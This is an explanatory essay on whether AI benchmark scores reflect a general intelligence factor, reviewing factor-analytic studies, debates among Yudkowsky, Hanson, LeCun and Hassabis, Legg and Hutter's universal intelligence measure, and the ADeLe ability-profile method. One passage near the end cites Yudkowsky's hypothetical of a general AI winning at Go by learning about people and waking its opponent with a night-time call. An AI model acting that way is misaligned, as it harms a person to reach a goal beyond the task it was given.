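Epoch AI computed principal components from the data behind its index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and AI models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it resembles a plain average. The second component was barely larger than expected in random data of the same size, and the others were no larger than noise.

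The second component gave positive weights to benchmarks that require an AI model to act on its own, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights to benchmarks of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The analyst found it hard to interpret until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The analyst named it "Claudiness" because the five AI models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

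Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on AI models that act on their own, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The analyst therefore considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world. The contrast remained in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering. But a deep world can still allow some specialisation. People have specific abilities as well as g, and an AI model could likewise have a strong common ability plus some extra skill from the training its developer favours.

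The finding of one large component is also less certain than it looks. Many AI models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, and the analysis estimated each missing score from those of the five most similar models. This may have made the benchmarks seem more closely related than they are.

In a contingent world, developers have to pay for each improvement on each benchmark, so AI models will keep improving in every field only while developers can afford to work on all of them. In a deep world, models should also improve in fields that nobody works on.

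Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still treats the question of why scores rise together as open. It suggests that a shared cause may be the length of context over which an AI model can reason coherently. If so, we would expect the index to predict performance on long projects better than on short puzzles.

There is some evidence that AI models improve at tasks they weren't trained for. They have become better at Epoch AI's puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers probably didn't include in the later stages of training. On MirrorCode, where they have to rebuild large software packages, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. These results count against the extreme view that models improve only at what they are trained on. However, a new game and a rare programming language still resemble things the models have seen,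 and Epoch AI considers it less clear what happens on tasks further from the training data.

### What factor studies of AI models have found

Several researchers have analysed AI benchmarks the way psychologists analyse mental tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 language models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between task scores. They identified three correlated factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, but the sample was small and the statistical model fitted poorly.

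Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and kept 591, removing the rest mostly because they were too similar to others. They expected the 12 tests to fall into four categories of human ability (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge), but the statistical model with those categories failed. They instead found a general factor and one smaller factor that combined reading with knowledge.

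The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because language models can take very long tests without getting tired, which makes the scores more reliable. The average fell to 0.63 for the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, still higher than for people. The battery was also narrow. All the tests used text, none measured spatial ability, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more.

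A general factor could appear whether AI models score well on every test because they have learned the relevant material, which the researchers call achievement, or because they can solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers therefore did not conclude that they had found artificial general intelligence.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 AI models on 10 benchmarks and also found a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, and Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks.

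| Study | AI models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Burnell et al. and Kearns give the factor's share of only the variance that the tests have in common. The others give its share of all the variance, including what is specific to each test, which makes the same factor look smaller. Krakauer also used principal components on only five tests, which raises his figure.

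Krakauer's AI models ranged from Llama 2 to the first reasoning models, and such a wide range raises the correlations between tasks, as it does for Epoch's benchmarks. Including more unusual tasks would probably have lowered them. All of these percentages depend on the models and tasks chosen, and a larger one is not in itself better evidence for a common cause.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

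Krakauer tested whether the correlations arise only because AI models improve over time. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. He subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark's scores and compared how far each model was above or below the score expected for its release date. All ten correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

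General progress therefore raised the correlations but did not create most of them. This is useful to someone choosing between AI models of the same age, because it suggests that a model ahead in one common field still tends to be ahead in others. But the finding rests on only 19 models and on five benchmarks that developers know well, so it can't rule out that the better models came from developers who worked harder on all five.

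Krakauer also argues that the general factor has risen and fallen. He divided AI models by release date and compared them on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | AI models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
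| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers first improved their AI models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more text. Later they began to specialise, for instance in long chains of reasoning or tool use.

The last row is very weak evidence for this. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven AI models from the third period, the first component reached 64% one time in twenty, even though shuffling removes any real relationship. With only four models, a figure that high comes up by chance more often. He accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor in the last period, and his tests found no significant second factor in any period where he could run them.

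The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is based on seven or eight AI models in each period. The models may have become more specialised, but rising average scores on the benchmarks could also have caused the drop. As more models approach full marks on a test, the remaining differences between them depend increasingly on a few odd questions. This lowers the test's correlations with other tests even if the models are no more specialised than before.

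Krakauer then removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores. The remaining correlations were mostly negative and averaged −0.24, which he takes as a sign that AI models trade one ability for another. But the calculation makes negative correlations almost inevitable. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing the first component is much like subtracting each AI model's average from its scores. A model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others, so the remaining correlations average about −1/4 even if no ability comes at the expense of another.

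The correlations that remained positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. This suggests that groups of related abilities exist below the general factor, as in the human hierarchy, although the correlation between mathematics and science was much weaker in the later of the two periods that Krakauer compared.

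### Whether the general factor is only size

Larger AI models tend to do better at most tasks, so the general factor might simply reflect size, measured by the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the study by Ilić and Gignac, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Most of the improvement came in models with up to about 10 billion parameters.

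Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. He used scores from a public leaderboard of open models, which closed in March 2025. The scores covered 19 kinds of multiple-choice problem, such as detecting sarcasm, interpreting dates and keeping track of shuffled objects. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In a second statistical model, where size affects several capabilities and each of these affects the test scores, the largest factor accounted for only 41% and the next for 36%.

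His own figures only partly support the argument. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, so more than half was due to something else. When he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still as high as the average correlation between mental tests in people. If size were the whole factor, the correlation should have fallen to about zero.

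It also isn't clear that size caused the dominant factor to split. Kearns added size to the analysis but also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which they tend to rise. An analysis of the rescaled scores without size also split the factor, into parts with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. As with Thurstone's abilities, several factors can also be compatible with a general one. All three of Kearns's main factors increased with size, so they probably correlate with one another.

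Kearns also tested how well his approach predicts results on new tasks. He left out one of the 19 tasks at a time, estimated five capabilities for each AI model from the other 18, and used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to the missing task. Then he predicted the scores of the top 20%. This table gives the average squared error on the rescaled scores, so lower is better:

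| Basis for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

His approach beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the advantage comes from one task, which involves working out from a list of someone's activities when they could have done something. Without that task, the average error is 0.89 for his approach and 0.99 for principal components.

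Forecasts based only on a model's number of parameters have two to three times the error of forecasts that use test scores. The general factor therefore cannot be only size, and test scores must contain a good deal of information about capability that size does not.

Even if the general factor matched size perfectly, the factor could still be real, because size could be the common cause. Making an AI model larger may improve it at many tasks at once, including untested ones. That would be closer to the deep world than to the contingent one, although the common cause would be a feature of how developers build AI models rather than a single mental ability.

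Kearns kept nearly every model on the leaderboard, but many open models are slight modifications of one another. His 4,395 models therefore provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Ilić and Gignac removed most of their models for this reason.

### How to separate the explanations

Epoch AI proposes testing AI models on an unusual benchmark that could not have been in their training data, to see whether the results correlate with general capability. If scores on different tasks rise together because they depend on a shared underlying ability, the correlation should be strong. If they rise together because developers work on many tasks at once, it should be weak or absent, since no developer would have worked on this one.

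Such a benchmark is hard to find because developers don't publish all their training data, so outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for an AI model. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also attract more attention, so a collection of well-known "unusual" tests would exaggerate how often general capability fails to help.

The results of Haznitrama and colleagues show how hard it is to interpret a test like this. They ran three tests adapted from human psychology on up to ten AI models. The models' average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks, as we would expect if a common ability affected both. But their scores on Raven's matrices, presented as images, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09.

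With ten AI models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.7. The models also tended to do worse with images than with text, and some described shapes that weren't there. A model that reasons well might therefore fail the puzzles because it can't see them properly. A better test would present the same unusual problem in several forms and use many more models.

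An experiment on a single AI model would avoid the problem of comparing different ones. Researchers could copy a model, train one copy further in a single field, and give both copies tests in many other fields. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Expected effect on other fields |
|---|---|
| One common ability | Improvement everywhere if training raises that ability, otherwise none |
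| Overlapping small abilities | Improvement only where a field uses the same small abilities |
| Abilities that help one another | Improvement in fields that the trained skill helps, if the model goes on learning |
| Widely shared processes | Improvement in many fields if training strengthens those processes |
| Separate work by developers | Little or no improvement |

If training an AI model in mathematics improved its scores in programming but not in law, that would be evidence for overlapping abilities over either one common ability or entirely separate ones. Improvement in every field would be harder to interpret, because a common ability and widely shared processes could both produce it. Researchers would then have to find out what had changed inside the model, for instance by disabling parts of it and checking which scores fell.

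Psychologists can't make identical copies of a person or control everything that person learns between two tests. With AI models, the main obstacle to such experiments is the cost of training. Comparing many models is cheaper, but the comparison should include only models of similar size released within a few months of each other. Otherwise, differences in size and general progress could make scores correlate strongly on even the most unusual benchmark.

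## Whether there is a core of general intelligence

Scores on different tasks can rise together for several reasons, so correlations alone don't show that people or AI models have a core of general intelligence. Arguments about such a core often run together three claims:

- Agents that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others.
- A single mechanism lets an agent learn many different fields.
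- An agent with enough of that mechanism will succeed in any field.

People can share a common learning mechanism even if their scores in different fields are not positively correlated. Suppose everyone learns by the same mechanism at the same speed and divides 10,000 hours between law and chemistry. Whoever knows more law will know less chemistry, so the two scores will have a perfect negative correlation.

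The mechanism also does not guarantee success. People can learn to read many scripts, but nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script of ancient Crete, partly because so few texts survive.

### What separates people from chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues for a core of general intelligence by comparing species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person who has seen both can design a dam with a honeycomb inside it. Our ancestors didn't evolve to study relativity or build skyscrapers, yet people are far better than chimpanzees at physics and architecture. Yudkowsky infers that such fields share underlying problems, which human brains solve better than chimpanzee brains do.

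He distinguishes this ability from g, which describes differences among people. He says that someone who wants to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up, not why some pigeons fly faster than others.

Yudkowsky doesn't think people are perfectly general. They learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, and perhaps no mind that fits inside the universe could recover a message scrambled by a secure hash function.

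The comparison is strong evidence that people can learn a much wider range of things than chimpanzees can. It is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because people also have language, longer childhoods and thousands of years of other people's discoveries to learn from. Yudkowsky himself allows that the difference may consist of several new mental processes and a bigger brain.

### A bundle of correlations

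Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, defends a more modest idea of intelligence as a bundle of useful correlations, like strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and nearly everything else that takes muscle. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but we may not be able to say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

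Alexander notes that mathematical and verbal SAT scores correlate at 0.72, nearly as closely as the grip strength of a person's two hands, at 0.76. This makes "intelligence" about as useful a word as "strength", but it doesn't show that a core of general intelligence exists.

His better evidence for a common mechanism comes from AI. Many researchers used to build expert knowledge of language or vision into their systems. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that such systems are eventually outperformed by simpler ones with more computing power and data. OpenAI trained large networks on huge amounts of text, apparently without using insights from linguistics, and GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at a very wide range of tasks.

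The bitter lesson supports the claim that one training method can teach many fields, but it doesn't follow that a single AI model should learn them all. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept the lesson but still favour specialised systems. They expect researchers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding, but think the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

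One reply to Alexander imagines a football quotient, a score that adds up skills such as dribbling and shooting. It would be a useful guide to how well people play football, and perhaps basketball. Suppose the test also has a written part about the rules. American adults who know the rules probably play somewhat better. GPT-4 might score near the top on the written part but couldn't take the physical part. A trained monkey might manage the physical part but would do badly on the written one.

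On this view, people's abilities are correlated because nearly everyone has the same architecture, which includes vision, long-term memory, language and muscle control. AI systems can have some of these and lack others, so it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is more intelligent than a self-driving car.

This is a good objection to ranking every possible AI system by one number, but a weaker one to the idea of a common mechanism, because developers have since added images, tools and forms of memory to the same general kind of network. These additions don't necessarily work as well as the rest of the system. In METR's 2025 comparison, AI models had far shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight than for programming.

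### Many separate pieces of know-how

The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated Yudkowsky on the subject, thinks ability consists mostly of many separate pieces of know-how. If he is right, a brilliant lawyer and a brilliant surgeon have less in common than their success suggests, and an AI model would have to acquire the know-how of both professions to match them.

Large language models fit both views. They learn every field by the same method, as we would expect if there were a core. But they also learn from an enormous collection of text that records much of human know-how, so they could do well in many fields without one. Performance in a field that the text doesn't cover would be better evidence, which is why Epoch AI wants unusual benchmarks.

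Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that an AI model could also be broadly able without any underlying property called intelligence. They define generality as average performance across the tasks a model may face, whatever produces that performance. They also warn that an average can hide important differences. Two models may succeed equally often even though one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other only at trivial ones.

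They therefore propose a second measure, which is higher when a model's successes cover a narrower range of difficulty. This measure can't be used alone, because a more capable model can score lower on it. Suppose one model solves every task up to a difficulty of 1, and another solves every task up to a difficulty of 2. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but their formula gives it a generality of 1.2, compared with 3.5 for the first.

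Dhar and colleagues show that researchers can measure the breadth of a model's abilities without assuming a core of general intelligence. This doesn't rule out such a core, and someone with a new task still needs to know whether the model's abilities will extend to it.

### General or universal

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the dispute that followed. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". People are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

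Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universally intelligent agent would act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis calls an architecture generally intelligent if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models come close to this, though he accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He also finds it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

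Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer that people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a box has 60 switches and a lamp that is either on or off for each setting of the switches. There are 2^60 settings, or about 10^18, so a full description of a typical box takes about 10^18 bits. A brain has perhaps 10^15 connections between its cells. Even if each connection stored several bits, no brain could learn how such a box behaves.

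But a typical box of this kind has no pattern. Its lamp might as well follow a long list of coin tosses, which nobody has any reason to learn. Medicine and navigation have a great deal of structure, so the fact that we can't learn most possible boxes is very weak evidence about how many useful fields we can learn.

Hassabis's appeal to what is possible in theory has the opposite problem, because it counts almost everything as general. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run a program that learns by trying every possible rule. People are remarkable because of how much they learn in one lifetime with one brain, so the limits on time and memory that he sets aside matter most.

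### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of artificial general intelligence. A system would qualify if it could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn to do useful tasks that people can't. They would judge a system by how quickly it learns new skills rather than by how many it already has.

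They expect specialists to outperform generalists because a system with limited resources does worse when it spreads them over unrelated tasks. Training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure, but can reduce performance when they compete for the same parts of a network. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. They doubt that an AI model that both predicted protein structures and folded laundry would be as good at either task as a specialist.

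This departs less from the idea of general intelligence than it seems to, because a system that can quickly learn any human task must have something very like the common mechanism that Yudkowsky describes. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to one by the AI researcher François Chollet, except that they refuse to call it general. They also allow for a system that sends each task to the right one of many specialists, which would look to its users like a single model that was good at everything.

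Measuring the speed of learning also requires deciding which fields matter. Suppose one system learns accounting in 10 hours and welding in 40, while another learns each in 20. The first is faster on average only if accounting gets more than two thirds of the weight. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

### A score for every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had tried to define universal intelligence exactly nearly two decades earlier. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or any other task that a computer could simulate. It gives the agent observations and rewards, and the rewards can never total more than 1. The agent's score is:

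Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment, and the weights, 2^(−K(μ)), add up to no more than 1.

The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. When an intelligence test shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

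Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight:

| Complexity of the environment | Most that it can add to the score |
|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.03 |
| 10 bits | 0.001 |
| 20 bits | 0.000001 |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10^−31 |

An agent that fails completely in a 20-bit environment therefore loses at most 2^−20, or less than one part in a million. Twenty bits is less than three typed letters, and a realistic simulation of surgery would take far more, so an agent could have a nearly perfect score and be useless as a surgeon.

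A very high score implies that the agent does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. The agent is therefore a promising candidate for unfamiliar tasks, but its score doesn't guarantee success at any particular complex one. A low score doesn't rule out success at a particular task either. IBM's computer Deep Blue was superb at chess but would get a very low score because it could do nothing else.

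Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, so they suggest that people may not be far ahead of some machine-learning programs. Nobody can calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the reference machine that runs it. Switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But a change of 20 bits can multiply the environment's weight by about a million.

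Hutter later helped show how serious this problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They construct an environment where AIXI's first action leaves it with no reward forever, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. They then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

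Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to identify a natural one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the simplicity argument for the weights. A universal score therefore has the same problem as the Artificial Analysis index, whose ranking depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

A high score doesn't require the ability to learn. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can come arbitrarily close to any achievable score by memorising what to do in the first steps, because later rewards count for very little in their version of the measure. If each step brings one of ten possible observations, a table for 20 steps needs about 10^20 entries, so nobody could build such an agent in practice. Still, a high score isn't proof that an agent has a core of general intelligence, since a large enough stock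 of memorised answers would produce nearly the same score.

### What no free lunch proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, every method of searching for the best solution does equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts the same.

For example, suppose a machine prints three digits, each 0 or 1, and we have to guess the third from the first two. There are eight possible sequences, and for any first two digits, the third is 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. The rule "the third digit will match the second" is therefore right for four of the eight sequences, and so is the rule "the third digit will differ from the second". But if the machine repeats the second digit 90% of the time, the first rule is right 90% of the time and the second only 10%.

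The theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but one method could still be much better than others at most problems in the actual world, which has regularities such as gravity that a learner can exploit. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence, it would also prove that people are no better at solving problems than chimpanzees. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because the measure gives simple environments more weight.

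Goldfeder and colleagues add that an agent with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. That is a problem only if the tasks have little in common. Suppose ten fields take 100 hours each to learn, and 80 of those hours cover material all ten share. Learning all ten takes 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 hours instead of 1,000. A specialist who spent all 280 hours on one field would probably still be better at it, but the generalist would give up much less than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. How much real fields share is an empirical question, and the answer also distinguishes Epoch AI's "deep" world from its "contingent" one.

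### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently an agent acquires skill, rather than the skill itself. His definition accounts for what the agent knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far it has to generalise from that experience.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten million practice games and the other after a hundred. They are equally skilled, but the second needed far less practice, so it is more likely to do well at the next new game. If its programmers had built in a good strategy, however, its short training would be much weaker evidence that it could learn another game as quickly.

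Benchmarks mostly measure skill. A developer can raise an AI model's score by training it on more examples like those in the benchmark, without making it better at learning. High scores in many fields are therefore weaker evidence for a common learning mechanism than rapid learning in a new field would be.

Which of two agents learns better can also depend on how long they have. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn, and another that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 on every turn. After 100 turns, the first agent has earned 90 and the second has earned 36. The second doesn't catch up until turn 640.

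People on both sides of the dispute over the word "general" think AI models still lack something important in how they learn. Hassabis said at Davos that artificial general intelligence might need one or two more breakthroughs, and he named gaps in the models' ability to learn (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, considers learning from experience one of the abilities still missing.

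GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that AI models are getting better at learning new tasks. But the score doesn't show how much Astra practiced on similar games during training, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account.

### From a core to accomplishment

Even a perfect learner would be bad at most things at first. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) says that AIXI could in theory learn any learnable task. Yet *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. Agents that already know a lot about Earth do better here, even if they would do worse in most other environments.

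Sometimes the necessary evidence isn't available. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner gives the player a $10 note for each yes answer. Any intelligent player would learn to say yes before the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

Long tasks also require reliability. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that when an AI model writes text piece by piece, its errors grow exponentially with the text's length. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will get through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs most of its mistakes can do much better.

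More intelligence doesn't shorten every part of a job. Suppose a research project takes ten months, with six months of thinking and four of waiting for experiments. An AI model that thinks a hundred times as fast would still take just over four months, finishing the project only about two and a half times as fast.

Defenders of a core can reply that a general agent can often find a way around such obstacles. People can't search through as many chess moves as a computer, but they built computers that can, so anyone with a laptop can now beat Magnus Carlsen. Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo could win at Go only by choosing good moves, whereas a sufficiently general AI system might learn about people, sleep and telephones, and wake its opponent with a call the night before the game.

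Given enough time, an agent with a strong core of general intelligence might acquire much of the knowledge and equipment it lacks. But a hospital deciding whether to use the agent this month needs to know how much medicine it has already learned.

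## Whether ability profiles predict better than one number

An ability profile could help the hospital more than a total score would, because it reports medical knowledge separately. But separate scores nearly always fit past results better than one number does, simply because they give a statistical model more freedom. The extra scores are useful only if they improve predictions on tasks that researchers didn't use to fit the model.

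### Scoring questions and AI models on the same scales

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 18 scales to describe what a question requires and what an AI model can do. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

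The method has four steps:

1. The researchers wrote a rubric for each scale, with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 can answer a question at level 5.
2. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, giving each question a demand profile of 18 levels.
3. Fifteen AI models answered the questions. For each scale, the researchers plotted success against demand and found the level at which an AI model succeeds half the time. That level is its ability score, and the 18 scores are its ability profile.
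4. For each AI model, they trained a predictor that takes a question's demand levels, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance of success.

In the third step, they count a question with a logical reasoning demand of level 4 toward the logic score only if none of its other demands is above 4. Otherwise, an AI model could get a lower logic score because it failed a question for which it didn't know enough chemistry.

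Ability scores of this kind don't depend on how many hard questions a benchmark contains. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would have lowered its percentage of correct answers to below 40% but left its ability score at 4.3. Ability scores also stay the same when new AI models are added to the comparison, whereas ECI scores can change.

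The levels are less well supported. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people, but all five co-wrote the study. Nobody has checked the rule of thumb about one person in 100 or 10,000 against large samples of people.

### A question with a demand profile

If all A are B, some B are C, no C are D and every D is E, nothing follows about how A and E are related. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a question testing this might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, scored 4.3 for logical reasoning. We would expect it to solve slightly more than half of such questions if none of their other demands is above level 4.

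A simpler example with four abilities shows what a total score would leave out. It comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the study with the same title. The second AI model was added here for comparison.

| | Question's demand | First AI model | Second AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ability 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ability 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ability 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
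| Average | 1.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Both AI models have an average ability well above the question's average demand. The second model should succeed, but the first should fail because the question requires level 4 on the second ability and that model has only level 2.

Demand profiles can also explain why benchmarks with similar labels give different results. The small DeepSeek model correctly answered 90.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but only 13.3% of the Olympiad problems in the hard version of OlymMATH. A typical GSM8K question has a demand of 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning, while hard OlymMATH questions have demands of around 4 or 5 on some scales. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, slightly below its 61.8% on the easier version of OlymMATH, even though GPQA requires less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to GPQA's heavy demands for scientific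 knowledge.

A single scale could also fit these results if GPQA counts as harder than easy OlymMATH. The stronger evidence against a single scale is that different abilities improve for different reasons. Knowledge scores depended mostly on an AI model's size, while training in long chains of reasoning raised scores for logic and, more surprisingly, for understanding other minds. A large older model could therefore do better on some questions and a small reasoning model on others.

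### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues measured their predictor's accuracy by the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the AI model got right than to one it got wrong. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

They compared their predictor with two others. One used a numerical summary of the words in a question, and the other was a small Llama model that they had trained to read the question and predict success. To test the predictors on unfamiliar material, they left whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of the training data. The averages in this table give more weight to stronger AI models:

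| Questions being predicted | Demand levels | Summary of words | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

Predictions based on the demand levels are no better than the trained Llama model's on familiar tasks, but they gain an advantage as the questions become less familiar. Their probabilities were also closer to actual success rates on new benchmarks, differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other predictors.

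Predictive accuracy fell most for the reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. That limitation is serious now because today's leading models are far more capable than o1, the strongest model they tested.

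Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how AI models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.85. AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

### How much of the accuracy comes from separate abilities

These results are good evidence that demand levels help predict success on new questions. They are weaker evidence that a profile predicts better than one number, because neither of the other predictors combined a general score with a single difficulty rating for each question. Zhou and colleagues mention average accuracy as a baseline, but it predicts the same chance of success for every question, so its AUROC must be 0.5.

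A single difficulty rating could do much better than that. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and an AI model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A predictor based only on whether each question is easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.81, the same as the demand levels achieved on new tasks.

The study's predictor learns directly from an AI model's earlier answers how success varies with the demands, without using the 18 ability scores. Its accuracy figures therefore don't test those scores, though the scores may explain a failure well.

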